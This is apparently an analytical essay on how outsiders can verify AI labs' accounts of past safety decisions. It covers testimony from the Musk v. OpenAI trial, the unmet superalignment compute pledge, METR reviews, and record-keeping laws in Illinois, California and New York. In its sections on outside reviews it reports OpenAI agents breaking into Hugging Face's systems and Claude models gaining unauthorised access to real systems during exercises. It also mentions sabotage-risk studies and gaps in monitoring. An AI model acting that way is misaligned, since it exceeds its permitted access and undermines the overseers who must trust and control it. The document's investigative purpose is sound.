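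If Altman knowingly misled Murati, his own chief technology officer, about an approval, outsiders would have less reason to rely on what he tells them about approvals. It wouldn't show that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review, because Murati checked his claim and the model may then have gone through the board as usual.

Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related" and said she had wanted him to lead with clarity and not undermine her. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* quotes her concern that he would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Citing her as a witness to reckless disregard for safety goes beyond her evidence. But when a manager tells people different things, they remember the same decision differently, and each can later give a sincere account that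 the others know to be wrong.

When Altman testified on 12 May, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked whether he was trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman replied, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Asked whether he always told the truth, he said he was sure there were times in his life when he had not. That admission has almost no value as evidence, because an honest person would have to give the same answer. Questions about the conversation with Murati would have been more useful than questions about his character.

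### The promise of 20% of compute

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to look for ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. The team aimed to solve the problem within four years, Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI pledged to give it "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (compute is computing power, mostly time on specialised chips). Farrow and Marantz put the pledge's potential value at more than a billion dollars. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, told them the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool".

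Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told Farrow and Marantz that it actually got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. If 20% was worth a billion dollars, that share was worth $50 million to $100 million. One researcher said most of the team's compute was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024.

The researchers believed that OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes. In the article, its denial directly follows the claim about hardware, not the estimate of 1% to 2%. Someone summarising the article could easily write that OpenAI disputes the estimate, which may well be true, but the published denial doesn't establish it.

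The pledge and the estimate are also percentages of different things. OpenAI promised a fifth of what it had secured by July 2023, whereas the four people compared the team's share with the company's compute while they worked there. If the total grew in the meantime, a small share of the new total would be a larger share of the old one:

| Company's compute, compared with July 2023 | What 1–2% of it comes to, as a share of the July 2023 amount |
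|---|---|
| The same | 1–2% |
| Twice as much | 2–4% |
| Five times as much | 5–10% |
| Ten times as much | 10–20% |

Growth alone would therefore account for the gap only if OpenAI's compute had increased at least tenfold, which is very unlikely because the team lasted less than a year.

A more generous reading is that OpenAI promised to provide the compute over four years. To use invented numbers, if OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute and promised the team 20, spread evenly over four years, the team would get 5 units a year. If the whole company used 300 units in the first year, the team's share would be 1.7%. That is within the range the four people gave, and OpenAI could still say it was on schedule. The part of the pledge that Farrow and Marantz quote doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't include a schedule for providing the compute.

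The rest of the story doesn't fit well with the idea that OpenAI planned to deliver the compute evenly over four years. According to Farrow and Marantz, Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If there had been a four-year plan, she could have told him so. An even schedule also wouldn't explain why most of the team's share was on the oldest chips.

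The four people's estimate has weaknesses too. They probably knew their own team's allocation well, since they had to plan experiments around it. The company's total is harder for a researcher to know, and all four could have relied on a figure that one of them worked out. But their error in the total would have to be very large for OpenAI to have kept its pledge. If the team got 20% of the company's compute and its members thought it got 2%, their estimate was off by a factor of ten.

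Murati reportedly said that the commitment had never been realistic, which also raises the question of whether OpenAI's leaders were honest when they made it in 2023. They might have believed in the pledge, then found that ChatGPT's growth needed the chips. In that case, Murati could have concluded only in hindsight that it had been unrealistic. Or the leaders might have known from the start that they couldn't deliver it, in which case the announcement misled the public and the researchers who stayed because of it. A compute budget from June 2023 would help show which explanation is right, especially if it had a line for the new team.

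Mowshowitz accuses OpenAI of trying to make people forget the promise. He writes that someone once broke a similar promise to him about funding a company, so he may be quicker than most people to see bad faith here.

This is probably the easiest of the disputes to settle. Companies that share chips among teams normally schedule the work with software that logs which team used which machines and for how long. Adding up each team's monthly use from July 2023 to May 2024 would confirm or refute the estimate in an afternoon. OpenAI could publish each team's share without revealing how many chips it owned.

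### What the critics had to gain

Amodei runs one of OpenAI's main competitors, so his descriptions of Altman may be biased. His notes are less open to this objection than what he says now, to the extent that he wrote them before he had a rival company to promote. But he was already involved in OpenAI's internal disputes. Sutskever wrote in his memo that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever testified that he didn't know exactly what Amodei's conditions were but thought they were unfair.

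Parts of Amodei's account are easier to check than others. Amodei says that as Microsoft was about to invest in OpenAI, he found a new provision in the agreement that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with other companies. He says Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman doesn't remember this. The contract and its drafts can show whether the provision was there and when it first appeared, but not what Altman said about it. Farrow and Marantz report that Amodei brought in another colleague to confirm the text, and that colleague could be asked what Altman said.

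Anthropic had a direct interest in the events of November 2023. Sutskever testified that, the weekend after Altman's dismissal, OpenAI's directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Anthropic co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call about it. Sutskever opposed the idea and didn't know which side had approached the other. The talks ended almost at once, and he recalled that Anthropic had raised practical obstacles.

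Sutskever had reasons both to criticize OpenAI and to protect it when he testified. He had founded a rival company in 2024, but he still owned a stake in OpenAI that had risen in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His memo is best read as the case for one side. He wrote it at the directors' request to persuade them, he had thought about replacing Altman for at least a year before the dismissal, and he told the lawyers that he considered "termination" appropriate when he compiled it.

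Most of its evidence also came through one person, Murati. Sutskever testified that she had supplied most or all of the screenshots. Its claim that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, for similar behaviour also came from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever didn't ask Lightcap about it. He hadn't checked other claims with the people they named either, because, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

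The case Farrow and Marantz present depends on many small incidents adding up, so it matters whether the reports are independent. For example, a chief executive might be accused of ten minor deceptions, each 1.5 times as likely to be reported if the executive is habitually deceptive as if not. If the reports are independent, they multiply the odds of habitual deception by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, which raises a reader's probability from 50% to 98%. If all ten came from one colleague who was collecting examples, they might be only as strong as two independent reports. They would then multiply the odds by $1.5^2$, or 2.25, and raise the probability from 50% to 69%.

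Amodei's notes and Sutskever's memo count as more than one source because they cover different periods and, according to Farrow and Marantz, the two men were never close friends. But the fifty-two pages of screenshots are not independent of one another, and neither collection is a fair sample of what happened at OpenAI. Outsiders can't easily fill the gaps because Sutskever sent his memo as a disappearing message, a law firm's inquiry into the dismissal ended without a written report, and people still dispute how the minutes recorded one director's vote.

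Sworn testimony has a different bias, because each side's lawyers ask only what they think will help. Sutskever also often said he couldn't remember, and his lawyer told him not to answer when Molo asked how much his stake was worth. But both sides can question a witness. If Sutskever's memo had only leaked, readers would have seen the heading about lying and the screenshots beneath it, but they would not have learned that he had never spoken to Kwon.

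### Musk's account on the stand

Musk had the most obvious motive, since, as Khaleej Times points out, he could benefit if the lawsuit held back a competitor of xAI, which is now part of his company SpaceX. He testified for more than seven hours over two days, and *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*, an Ars Technica article, describes documents that contradicted him. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt confronted him about having called members of the company's safety team "jackasses". Musk also admitted he didn't know what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues them.

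Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that Musk said running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and agreed, when Savitt asked, that xAI had that risk too. Musk objected to turning a charity into a business, so his answer didn't contradict his legal case, but it did make his concern for safety look less consistent.

A 2016 email may be more damaging to Musk's account of the past. According to a longform.social post whose authorship is unclear, he told a colleague that setting up OpenAI as a nonprofit might have been "the wrong move", because Google's AI company DeepMind was moving so fast. If the email exhibit confirms this, Musk doubted the nonprofit structure about eight years before he sued OpenAI for abandoning it.

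Mowshowitz thinks Altman's version of the falling-out with Musk is more accurate than Musk's. His judgement carries some weight because he believes little of what Altman says on other subjects.

None of this affects the India test, which Microsoft confirmed before the trial. Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness, but her evidence doesn't depend on his honesty. The weaknesses in Musk's account matter for claims that rest on his word, such as what the founders promised him in 2015 and what he understood about their later plans.

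### A verdict about dates

The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours on 18 May 2026 and unanimously found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late. He had known about the company's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), and the law gave him three years to sue. KTVU's *Live updates* gives the limit as two to three years.

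The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims as filed too late. Fortune (2026) reported that she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding.

The case therefore ended before the jurors considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that they didn't consider whether Microsoft had helped. They also didn't consider OpenAI's argument that Musk's attempts to hire away its staff for a rival business should count against him.

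Even a verdict on the merits might not have settled the facts about safety reviews. Before the jury came in one day, Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The claims were about a charity's money and purpose, so jurors could have found for either side whether or not they believed Murati about the legal advice.

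The judge said the trial came down to "who the jurors are going to believe", and Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) described it as a contest over whether to trust Musk's or Altman's history of OpenAI. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) saw the central fight as whether either man would put safety ahead of money and control. Because the case was decided on the legal ground, the jurors never had to decide which man to believe. OpenAI would therefore be wrong to cite the result as proof that a jury rejected the criticisms of its safety record, and critics would be wrong to say that the company escaped on a technicality after the evidence had proved Musk's case.

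The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk said he would appeal. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date the time limit ran out was a question of fact. An appeal would probably depend on what Musk knew in 2021, which is unrelated to what Kwon told Altman about GPT-4 Turbo or how many chips the superalignment team received.

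## What outside reviewers with inside access can confirm

A company can agree to let outside reviewers read its internal files and question staff about them. People who read a leaked memo can't question the staff, but the agreement limits what reviewers see and publish. Trials and leaks also reveal only some records, since lawyers make public the ones they think will help their side and leakers release whatever they copied.

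Suppose a reviewer writes, "We found no evidence that the company delayed the model for commercial reasons." Readers can learn a lot from that if the reviewer searched the finance team's email, but almost nothing if the reviewer saw only a folder of safety memos that the company handed over. To judge the finding, readers need to know who chose the documents, who paid for the review, whether staff could talk without a manager in the room, whether the company could edit the report, and whether the reviewer was free to say what the company had held back.

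### METR's reviews and the power to block them

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has published many of the reviews that exist. In its early work testing GPT-4 and Claude, it had no right to tell anyone outside the labs what it found, and it asked people not to call the work an audit, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, and could draw on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

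METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe resulting from the model's own actions was "very low but not negligible". METR agreed, but found several of the supporting claims weak. It had read five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version and received answers from Anthropic to more than two dozen questions.

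Some of those answers contained information outsiders could not have known. Anthropic told METR privately that one set of experiments had methodological problems and had probably made the model look more capable of covert misbehaviour than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

METR found another problem by reading what Anthropic had already published. The risk report said that 0 of 16 staff surveyed believed the model could, with better tools, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But the system card, published with the model, shows that five had first said this was likely or already possible, then changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR wrote that the report's phrasing "somewhat overstates the results" and that the follow-up might have put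 pressure on the five. They may also have had good reasons to change their answers, such as having misread the question. The obvious way to find out would be to interview them alone.

Anthropic could redact METR's review or block its publication. It made little use of this power, and METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a general veto.

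Anthropic also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that the review was under way. This made the veto much less useful to Anthropic. Suppose a reviewer would agree with a company's claim 90% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false, and the company blocks every review that disagrees. A reader who initially thinks the claim is 50% likely to be true should raise that to 75% after seeing a favourable review, just as they would if the company had no veto. If the reader knows about the review and it never appears, they should drop to 12.5%, because a company with a true claim would rarely have had a review to block. A reader who had never heard of the review would stay at 50%.

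A company's veto over publication can do harm even if the company never uses it, because a reviewer who wants to publish may soften their criticism. If this raised the reviewer's chance of agreeing with a false claim from 30% to 60%, a favourable review would raise a reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to only 60%.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, none of which had the right to approve the published text. But any participating company could leave the project silently at any point before approving the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether others started and dropped out. The companies could also redact their own information, and METR mentioned redactions only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.

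METR also disclosed that it relies on good relationships with the companies and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". That rule is reasonable, but a reviewer who didn't depend on the companies for future access might leave out fewer claims.

Reviewers' dependence on AI companies for access is a bigger problem than their funding. METR says it is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, though AI companies have given it free access to models. A company unhappy with a review can't withhold a fee, but it can decline to take part in the next one.

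### A review of a past incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, took no payment, and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover and could redact any non-public information. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested.

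The reviewers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they depended on the files it gave them. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts of the agents' work, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. Transcripts chosen that way will show the worst behaviour but may miss what led up to it. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. To check that these were nearly complete, the reviewers picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript each had come from. They concluded that the agents in their files were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messaging. Many of the transcripts had gaps, however, so the files contained only a little over 90% of it.

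Someone reviewing a past decision could run the same check on email. They would pick 100 messages at random from the mail server's log for the week of the decision and count how many were in the folder the company had provided. If 30 were missing, they would know to ask the company why.

The review covers OpenAI's own choices in much less detail. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had paused some evaluations after a security investigation began on 5 July. OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July, and the incident began with the runs launched after that. Anyone judging OpenAI's safety decisions would want to know who approved the restart and what they had been told about the earlier problem. But the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation.

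OpenAI published its account the same day. It ran to 37 pages and the outside review to 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI says that it worked with METR and Redwood on a third-party assessment, which "informed its own analysis". The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was not part of their job, so their assessment should not be read as a check on that report. Where the two reports agree, the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two independent sources, because OpenAI supplied the data for both and used the reviewers' findings in its own.

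The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a broader proposal from July, in which independent researchers would lead or closely review inquiries into the worst incidents. They would interview staff, run the models involved and search the training data, which could take weeks or months. METR's proposal is mostly about why a model misbehaved, but a reviewer with that much access could also ask why managers let the model run.

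### When a company investigates itself

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Its *Alignment assessment of cybersecurity incidents* (2026) corrects that account in two ways.

In August, while gathering files for METR, Anthropic's staff noticed that the search had missed some transcripts, and they found a fourth case, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Preparing for an outside reader had made Anthropic's account more complete, though METR's investigation had not yet uncovered anything.

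Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said that the incidents were closer to operational failures, and that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September it thought that Claude had reasoned in a biased way, discounting strong evidence that the targets were real. Anthropic wrote that it had been wrong to judge the model's beliefs so firmly based only on Claude's own statements. Historians would make much the same mistake if they relied only on an executive's own account of a motive.

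These corrections made Anthropic's models look worse, so they deserve some credit as admissions. They also supported Anthropic's case for slowing frontier AI development, since the company cites the difficulty of testing models as one reason to slow down. Anthropic has given METR eight weeks, which the two can extend by agreement, and is letting its employees share confidential information. Those are better terms than OpenAI gave its reviewers.

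A company that has to find its own mistakes can take a long time to notice them. The fourth case happened in January, and Anthropic found it no earlier than August. OpenAI was faster, but The Decoder reports that after OpenAI's agents first misbehaved, at least a week passed before the company realised they had carried out the Hugging Face attack. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

Hugging Face had its own evidence of the attack, so OpenAI was not the only source on when it happened. Few internal incidents leave a record outside the company, so outsiders usually can't tell how long the company knew about an incident before disclosing it. A reviewer with access to internal alerts could tell how much of the delay came before anyone at the company noticed, which would point to weak monitoring, and how much came after, which would point to slow disclosure.

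Outsiders can also find weaknesses in a company's current safeguards that the company has missed. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally, according to METR's *Updates*.

### Scoring companies from public evidence

Outsiders can grade a company without inside access. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a panel of reviewers gave failing safety grades to three AI companies: xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, also compared current policies with old ones, which anyone with dated copies can do. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models and had gradually reversed that policy between 2024 and 2026.

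Scoring companies on whether they kept their promises is harder, because much of the evidence is private. For example, public evidence might show that a company kept six of its ten public commitments and broke one, but not what happened with the other three. Counting the unknown cases as failures gives the company 60%, while leaving them out gives it 86%. The first method would penalise a lab that kept its promises without publishing the evidence, and the second would reward a lab for hiding evidence of broken promises. A study should therefore report both scores.

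### The audits Illinois will require

A *framework compliance review* is an outside check on whether a company did what its safety framework said it would do. An Illinois law signed on 7 July 2026 will soon require an annual audit of this kind for frontier model developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California and New York have no such rule.

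Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must assess whether the developer complied with the law and whether its internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, another law firm's summary, says auditors must also look for material gaps. According to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a technology vendor's guide, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

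These audits will come closer to testing past decisions than most of METR's reviews do, because the auditor has to examine what the company did. If a lab's framework required a biosecurity test before every release, the auditor could compare the dates of the test and the launch.

However, each lab writes its own framework. If a lab promises to pause training when its safeguards fall behind, and then drops the promise, an auditor checking the new framework may find full compliance. The law partly deals with this by requiring the lab to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. That justification would be an early record of the lab's reasons, though written for the public.

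The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of revenue for any company the law covers. A lab worried about its reputation may care more about what the auditor publishes.

MS Law Group describes the model as borrowed partly from financial regulation, where companies normally pay their own auditors. The best-known failure of that arrangement involved Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for other services than for auditing. Andersen had approved accounts that Enron later had to correct, and its staff destroyed documents as an investigation approached. Companies still pay their auditors, but in 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and made independent directors, instead of executives, responsible for hiring them.

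Carahsoft says that an Illinois auditor must have no financial interest in the developer. But the developer hires the auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year. A regulator could weaken the auditor's incentive to please the developer by assigning auditors and paying them from a fund that all the labs pay into.

The Wirecard scandal shows why auditors also need evidence from outside the company. In 2020 the German payments company said €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist, although the accounting firm EY had approved its financial statements for years. An auditor can ask a bank directly whether money is there. Similarly, someone auditing an AI lab's claim that it delayed training could ask the cloud provider when the chips were in use.

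### What certifying a past decision would take

| Review | Subject | Company's control over what the public reads |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | A current risk report | Could redact or veto |
| METR on four companies, May 2026 | Risks from AI agents in use at the time | Could redact its own information or leave silently |
| METR and Redwood researchers at OpenAI, August 2026 | The agents' behaviour in a past incident | Set the dates and could redact |
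| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Compliance with the law and the company's framework | Public gets a summary and a redacted report |

Most outside reviews examine what a company is doing now. METR's list of updates includes ten assessments of companies' work from October 2025 to November 2026, and all ten dealt with models, tests, risk reports or monitoring systems that were current at the time. This focus is sensible for preventing accidents, but it means that none of the ten can confirm why Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022 or why Google held back LaMDA.

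To confirm a lab's account of a past safety decision, a reviewer would need to ask about the decision itself, such as "When could Anthropic have released Claude, and what reasons did its leaders give each other for waiting?" The reviewer would have to choose the search terms and see files from the finance and infrastructure teams as well as the safety team. Former employees would need a release from their confidentiality agreements, and current ones would need to speak without a manager or company lawyer present.

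The company would also have to agree to publication before it knew the result. It could still remove trade secrets, but the reviewer should be able to list each removal and say whether it affected the findings. METR already did part of this in its March 2026 review, where it judged whether Anthropic's stated reason for each removal was accurate and whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

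Even with inside access, a reviewer could confirm only narrow facts, for example, that a working model existed in June, that the servers would have been ready in September, and that three executives wrote in July about their fear of a race. The reviewer could not confirm that waiting gained the world a few months.

All of this is easier to arrange soon after the decision. Anthropic could ask a reviewer now to examine its six-week training delay, while the previous schedule is only weeks old and most of the people who changed it probably still work there.

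## Which records labs must keep, and how records disappear

A reviewer can compare a training schedule with the one it replaced only if somebody kept both. Much of the evidence about past decisions is lost unintentionally, because a chat program deletes old messages or two executives settle a question in person and don't write it down. People get rid of other records because they are afraid of who might read them.

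### Vanishing memos, spoken findings and disputed minutes

According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever sent his memo about Altman to OpenAI's independent directors as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He didn't send it to Altman, who he thought would find a way to make the directors' discussions disappear.

The memo survived anyway, and two years later Musk's lawyer showed Sutskever a copy as Exhibit 19. The separate memo about Brockman is harder to trace. Sutskever testified that his own lawyers had a copy, but his lawyer told him not to repeat anything she had told him about who else might have one. Disappearing email leaves the sender in control of the document, so a director who wanted to reread the memo or show it to a successor would probably have had to ask Sutskever.

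The inquiry into Altman's dismissal left outsiders even less to read. The directors who had dismissed him demanded the inquiry as a condition of leaving the board, and the law firm WilmerHale conducted it. In the interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow said that the findings were kept to oral briefings and that the public got only an 800-word press release from OpenAI.

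In that March 2024 release, OpenAI wrote that WilmerHale had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. This retrospective account of the board's reasons bears directly on the company's safety record, but outsiders can't see which documents or interviews support it.

People also disagree about who heard the findings. In a *New Yorker* passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Altman said he believed every director who joined after his return had received the briefings. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". A written report with a list of recipients would have settled the disagreement.

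WilmerHale may have had an ordinary legal reason for not writing a report. Musk had first sued OpenAI about a week before the press release, and his lawyers could have tried to obtain a written report. But WilmerHale also investigated Enron and WorldCom, which investors were suing, and Farrow points out that those inquiries produced hundreds of published pages.

Even written minutes can be disputed. When OpenAI was becoming a capped-profit company, director Holden Karnofsky objected that the plan undervalued the nonprofit that owned the company. The *New Yorker* reported that, according to notes from the time, he voted against the plan. A lawyer for the board then said his dissent "might be a flag to investigate further", and the minutes list him as abstaining, apparently without his consent. OpenAI replied that several employees recall him abstaining, and it gave the reporters the minutes.

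The minutes can't settle this because their accuracy is in question. The employees' memories are some evidence, though the vote was about seven years old by then. Karnofsky may also have voted against the plan and then agreed to abstain after the lawyer spoke, in which case the notes and the minutes could both be accurate. Karnofsky is Amodei's brother-in-law, so his recollection would need support as well. The best evidence would be the draft minutes, the emails in which the directors approved them, and the name of whoever took the notes.

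### Litigation holds and Google's deleted chats

A *litigation hold* is a company's duty to stop deleting relevant records once it expects a lawsuit. Its lawyers identify the people likely to have evidence, tell them to keep it, and have automatic deletion switched off for them.

Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a company loses electronic records that it should have kept and that nobody can replace. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to make up for it. The harshest penalties, such as telling jurors to presume the lost records were unfavourable, require a finding that the company intended to keep the evidence from its opponent.

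Google's chat program used to delete one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless someone in the conversation turned history on. Google left this setting in place for employees under litigation holds and relied on them to save relevant messages. It changed the practice in February 2023, and three federal judges have since ruled on the deletions.

In a lawsuit by the games company Epic over Google's app store, Judge James Donato found that Google had intended to deprive its opponents of the chats. He told jurors they could infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google, and in December 2023 they found for Epic. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He imposed no penalty for the chats because a penalty would not have changed the result, but he warned that the company might not be so lucky next time. In a case about online advertising,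 Judge Leonie Brinkema wrote in April 2025 that Google's conduct might well deserve sanctions, but she ruled against the company on other evidence. Google had defended its record by noting that it had produced more than four million documents in the search case alone.

The same habit therefore led to a damaging jury instruction against Google in one court and a reprimand in the others. Donato's instruction also shows that a missing message counts as evidence when the company could have turned off deletion, had a duty to do so, and chose not to.

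A litigation hold offers limited protection for the history of AI safety, because it can't recover what a company deleted before anyone expected a lawsuit. If a lab's chats expire after 30 days and its executives choose a release date in May, a hold that begins in September won't save their chats about that decision. A hold also covers only records relevant to the lawsuit, and most safety decisions never lead to one.

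### What lawyers can withhold

Some records survive but stay closed because of *attorney–client privilege*, which protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, but not the underlying facts. An engineer who told a company lawyer that a test finished on 9 March can keep that conversation private, but must still say when the test finished if properly asked.

A document also doesn't become privileged just because someone gives it to a lawyer, as Musk's lawyer objected when he asked Sutskever about the Brockman memo. Sutskever's lawyer gave a narrower reason for stopping Sutskever from answering, saying his answer would reveal what she had told him.

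In the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, the message most likely to show whether Altman misreported the legal department's view is one in which Kwon gave that view. OpenAI may be entitled to withhold it as privileged legal advice, but the privilege belongs to the company, so OpenAI could also choose to release it.

Companies can abuse the rule by copying lawyers into ordinary business emails. The US Justice Department accused Google of training staff to do this, and Brinkema criticised the company for misusing privilege. Courts limit this abuse by requiring a party to list the documents it withholds, usually with each one's date, author and recipients. A lab that published its own account of a decision could attach a similar list, so readers would at least know how many relevant documents it had withheld.

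### California's SB 53

When there is no lawsuit, the records a lab must keep depend mainly on new AI laws. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers of *frontier models*, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must then describe what it removed and why, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

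The law's only rule on keeping safety records applies to information that a company redacts. If a company redacts nothing, the rule doesn't require it to keep anything, even if its published summary leaves out most of what its testers found. The rule gives nobody a right to read the unredacted information, although the attorney general could seek it in a lawsuit.

SB 53 requires developers to report much more about their results than about their reasons. If a large developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish a justification within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must summarise the risks it found, but it doesn't have to explain why it released the model when it did or what alternatives it considered. Decisions to hold a model back are the ones companies most like to cite as restraint, but the law doesn't require any report of them because the duty to publish begins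 with deployment.

Normally every three months, large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries, like reports of serious incidents, are exempt from the state's public records law.

SB 53's ban on false statements is more useful for testing accounts of the past. It forbids developers from making "materially false or misleading" claims about catastrophic risks from their frontier models or about how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not make such claims about their compliance with their own frameworks. The ban could apply to an interview or a blog post about a decision made years earlier, because it isn't limited to official filings.

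The exception covers statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose an executive says that a bioweapons test finished before launch, when it finished a week after. If the executive had checked with the testing team and received the wrong date, the exception would probably apply. If the executive sincerely believed the statement but never checked it, a court might find it unreasonable, so the law can cover careless errors as well as lies. Good records would make it harder for a company to excuse an executive who ignored them, which gives companies a small incentive to keep fewer.

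The ban also would not cover claims about the risks of GPT-2 or the first Claude, because both models were far too small to count as frontier models. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine, which applies only to large developers and is at most $1 million per violation. A court would also have to decide whether a false reason for a delay was "material", since the company did delay the model.

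An employee may be the first to notice a false account. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a suspected violation to the attorney general. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and share the reports and responses with their directors every quarter. This creates a dated record of objections, kept outside the communications department.

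### What New York dropped from its law

New York first passed a law with much stronger record-keeping rules. The State of New York's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), which the governor signed in December 2025, required large developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol, with the dates of every revision, for as long as the model was in use plus five years. They had to keep test results for the same period, in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. The attorney general could ask to see the protocol with almost no redactions.

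The governor signed a replacement on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* drops the duty to keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated. A developer must keep only the information it redacts, for five years, as in California. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*, describes the core transparency requirements as "largely intact", which is accurate for the rules on publication but not for those on keeping evidence.

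If a company released a model in March 2027 and withdrew it in March 2030, the first version would have required the company to keep its test records until March 2035. Under the final version, the company could delete any test results that it had not redacted from a published document.

Five years may also be too short. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in February 2019 and published its disputed explanation in 2025. A five-year retention period that began with the decision would have ended in February 2024, before the records were needed to check that explanation.

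The amended ban on false statements is broader than the original in one way. The original covered only statements and omissions that a developer *knew* to be false or misleading, in or about the documents the law required. The amended ban matches California's, so the state doesn't have to prove that the developer knew. The maximum fines are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, a tenth of the original amounts.

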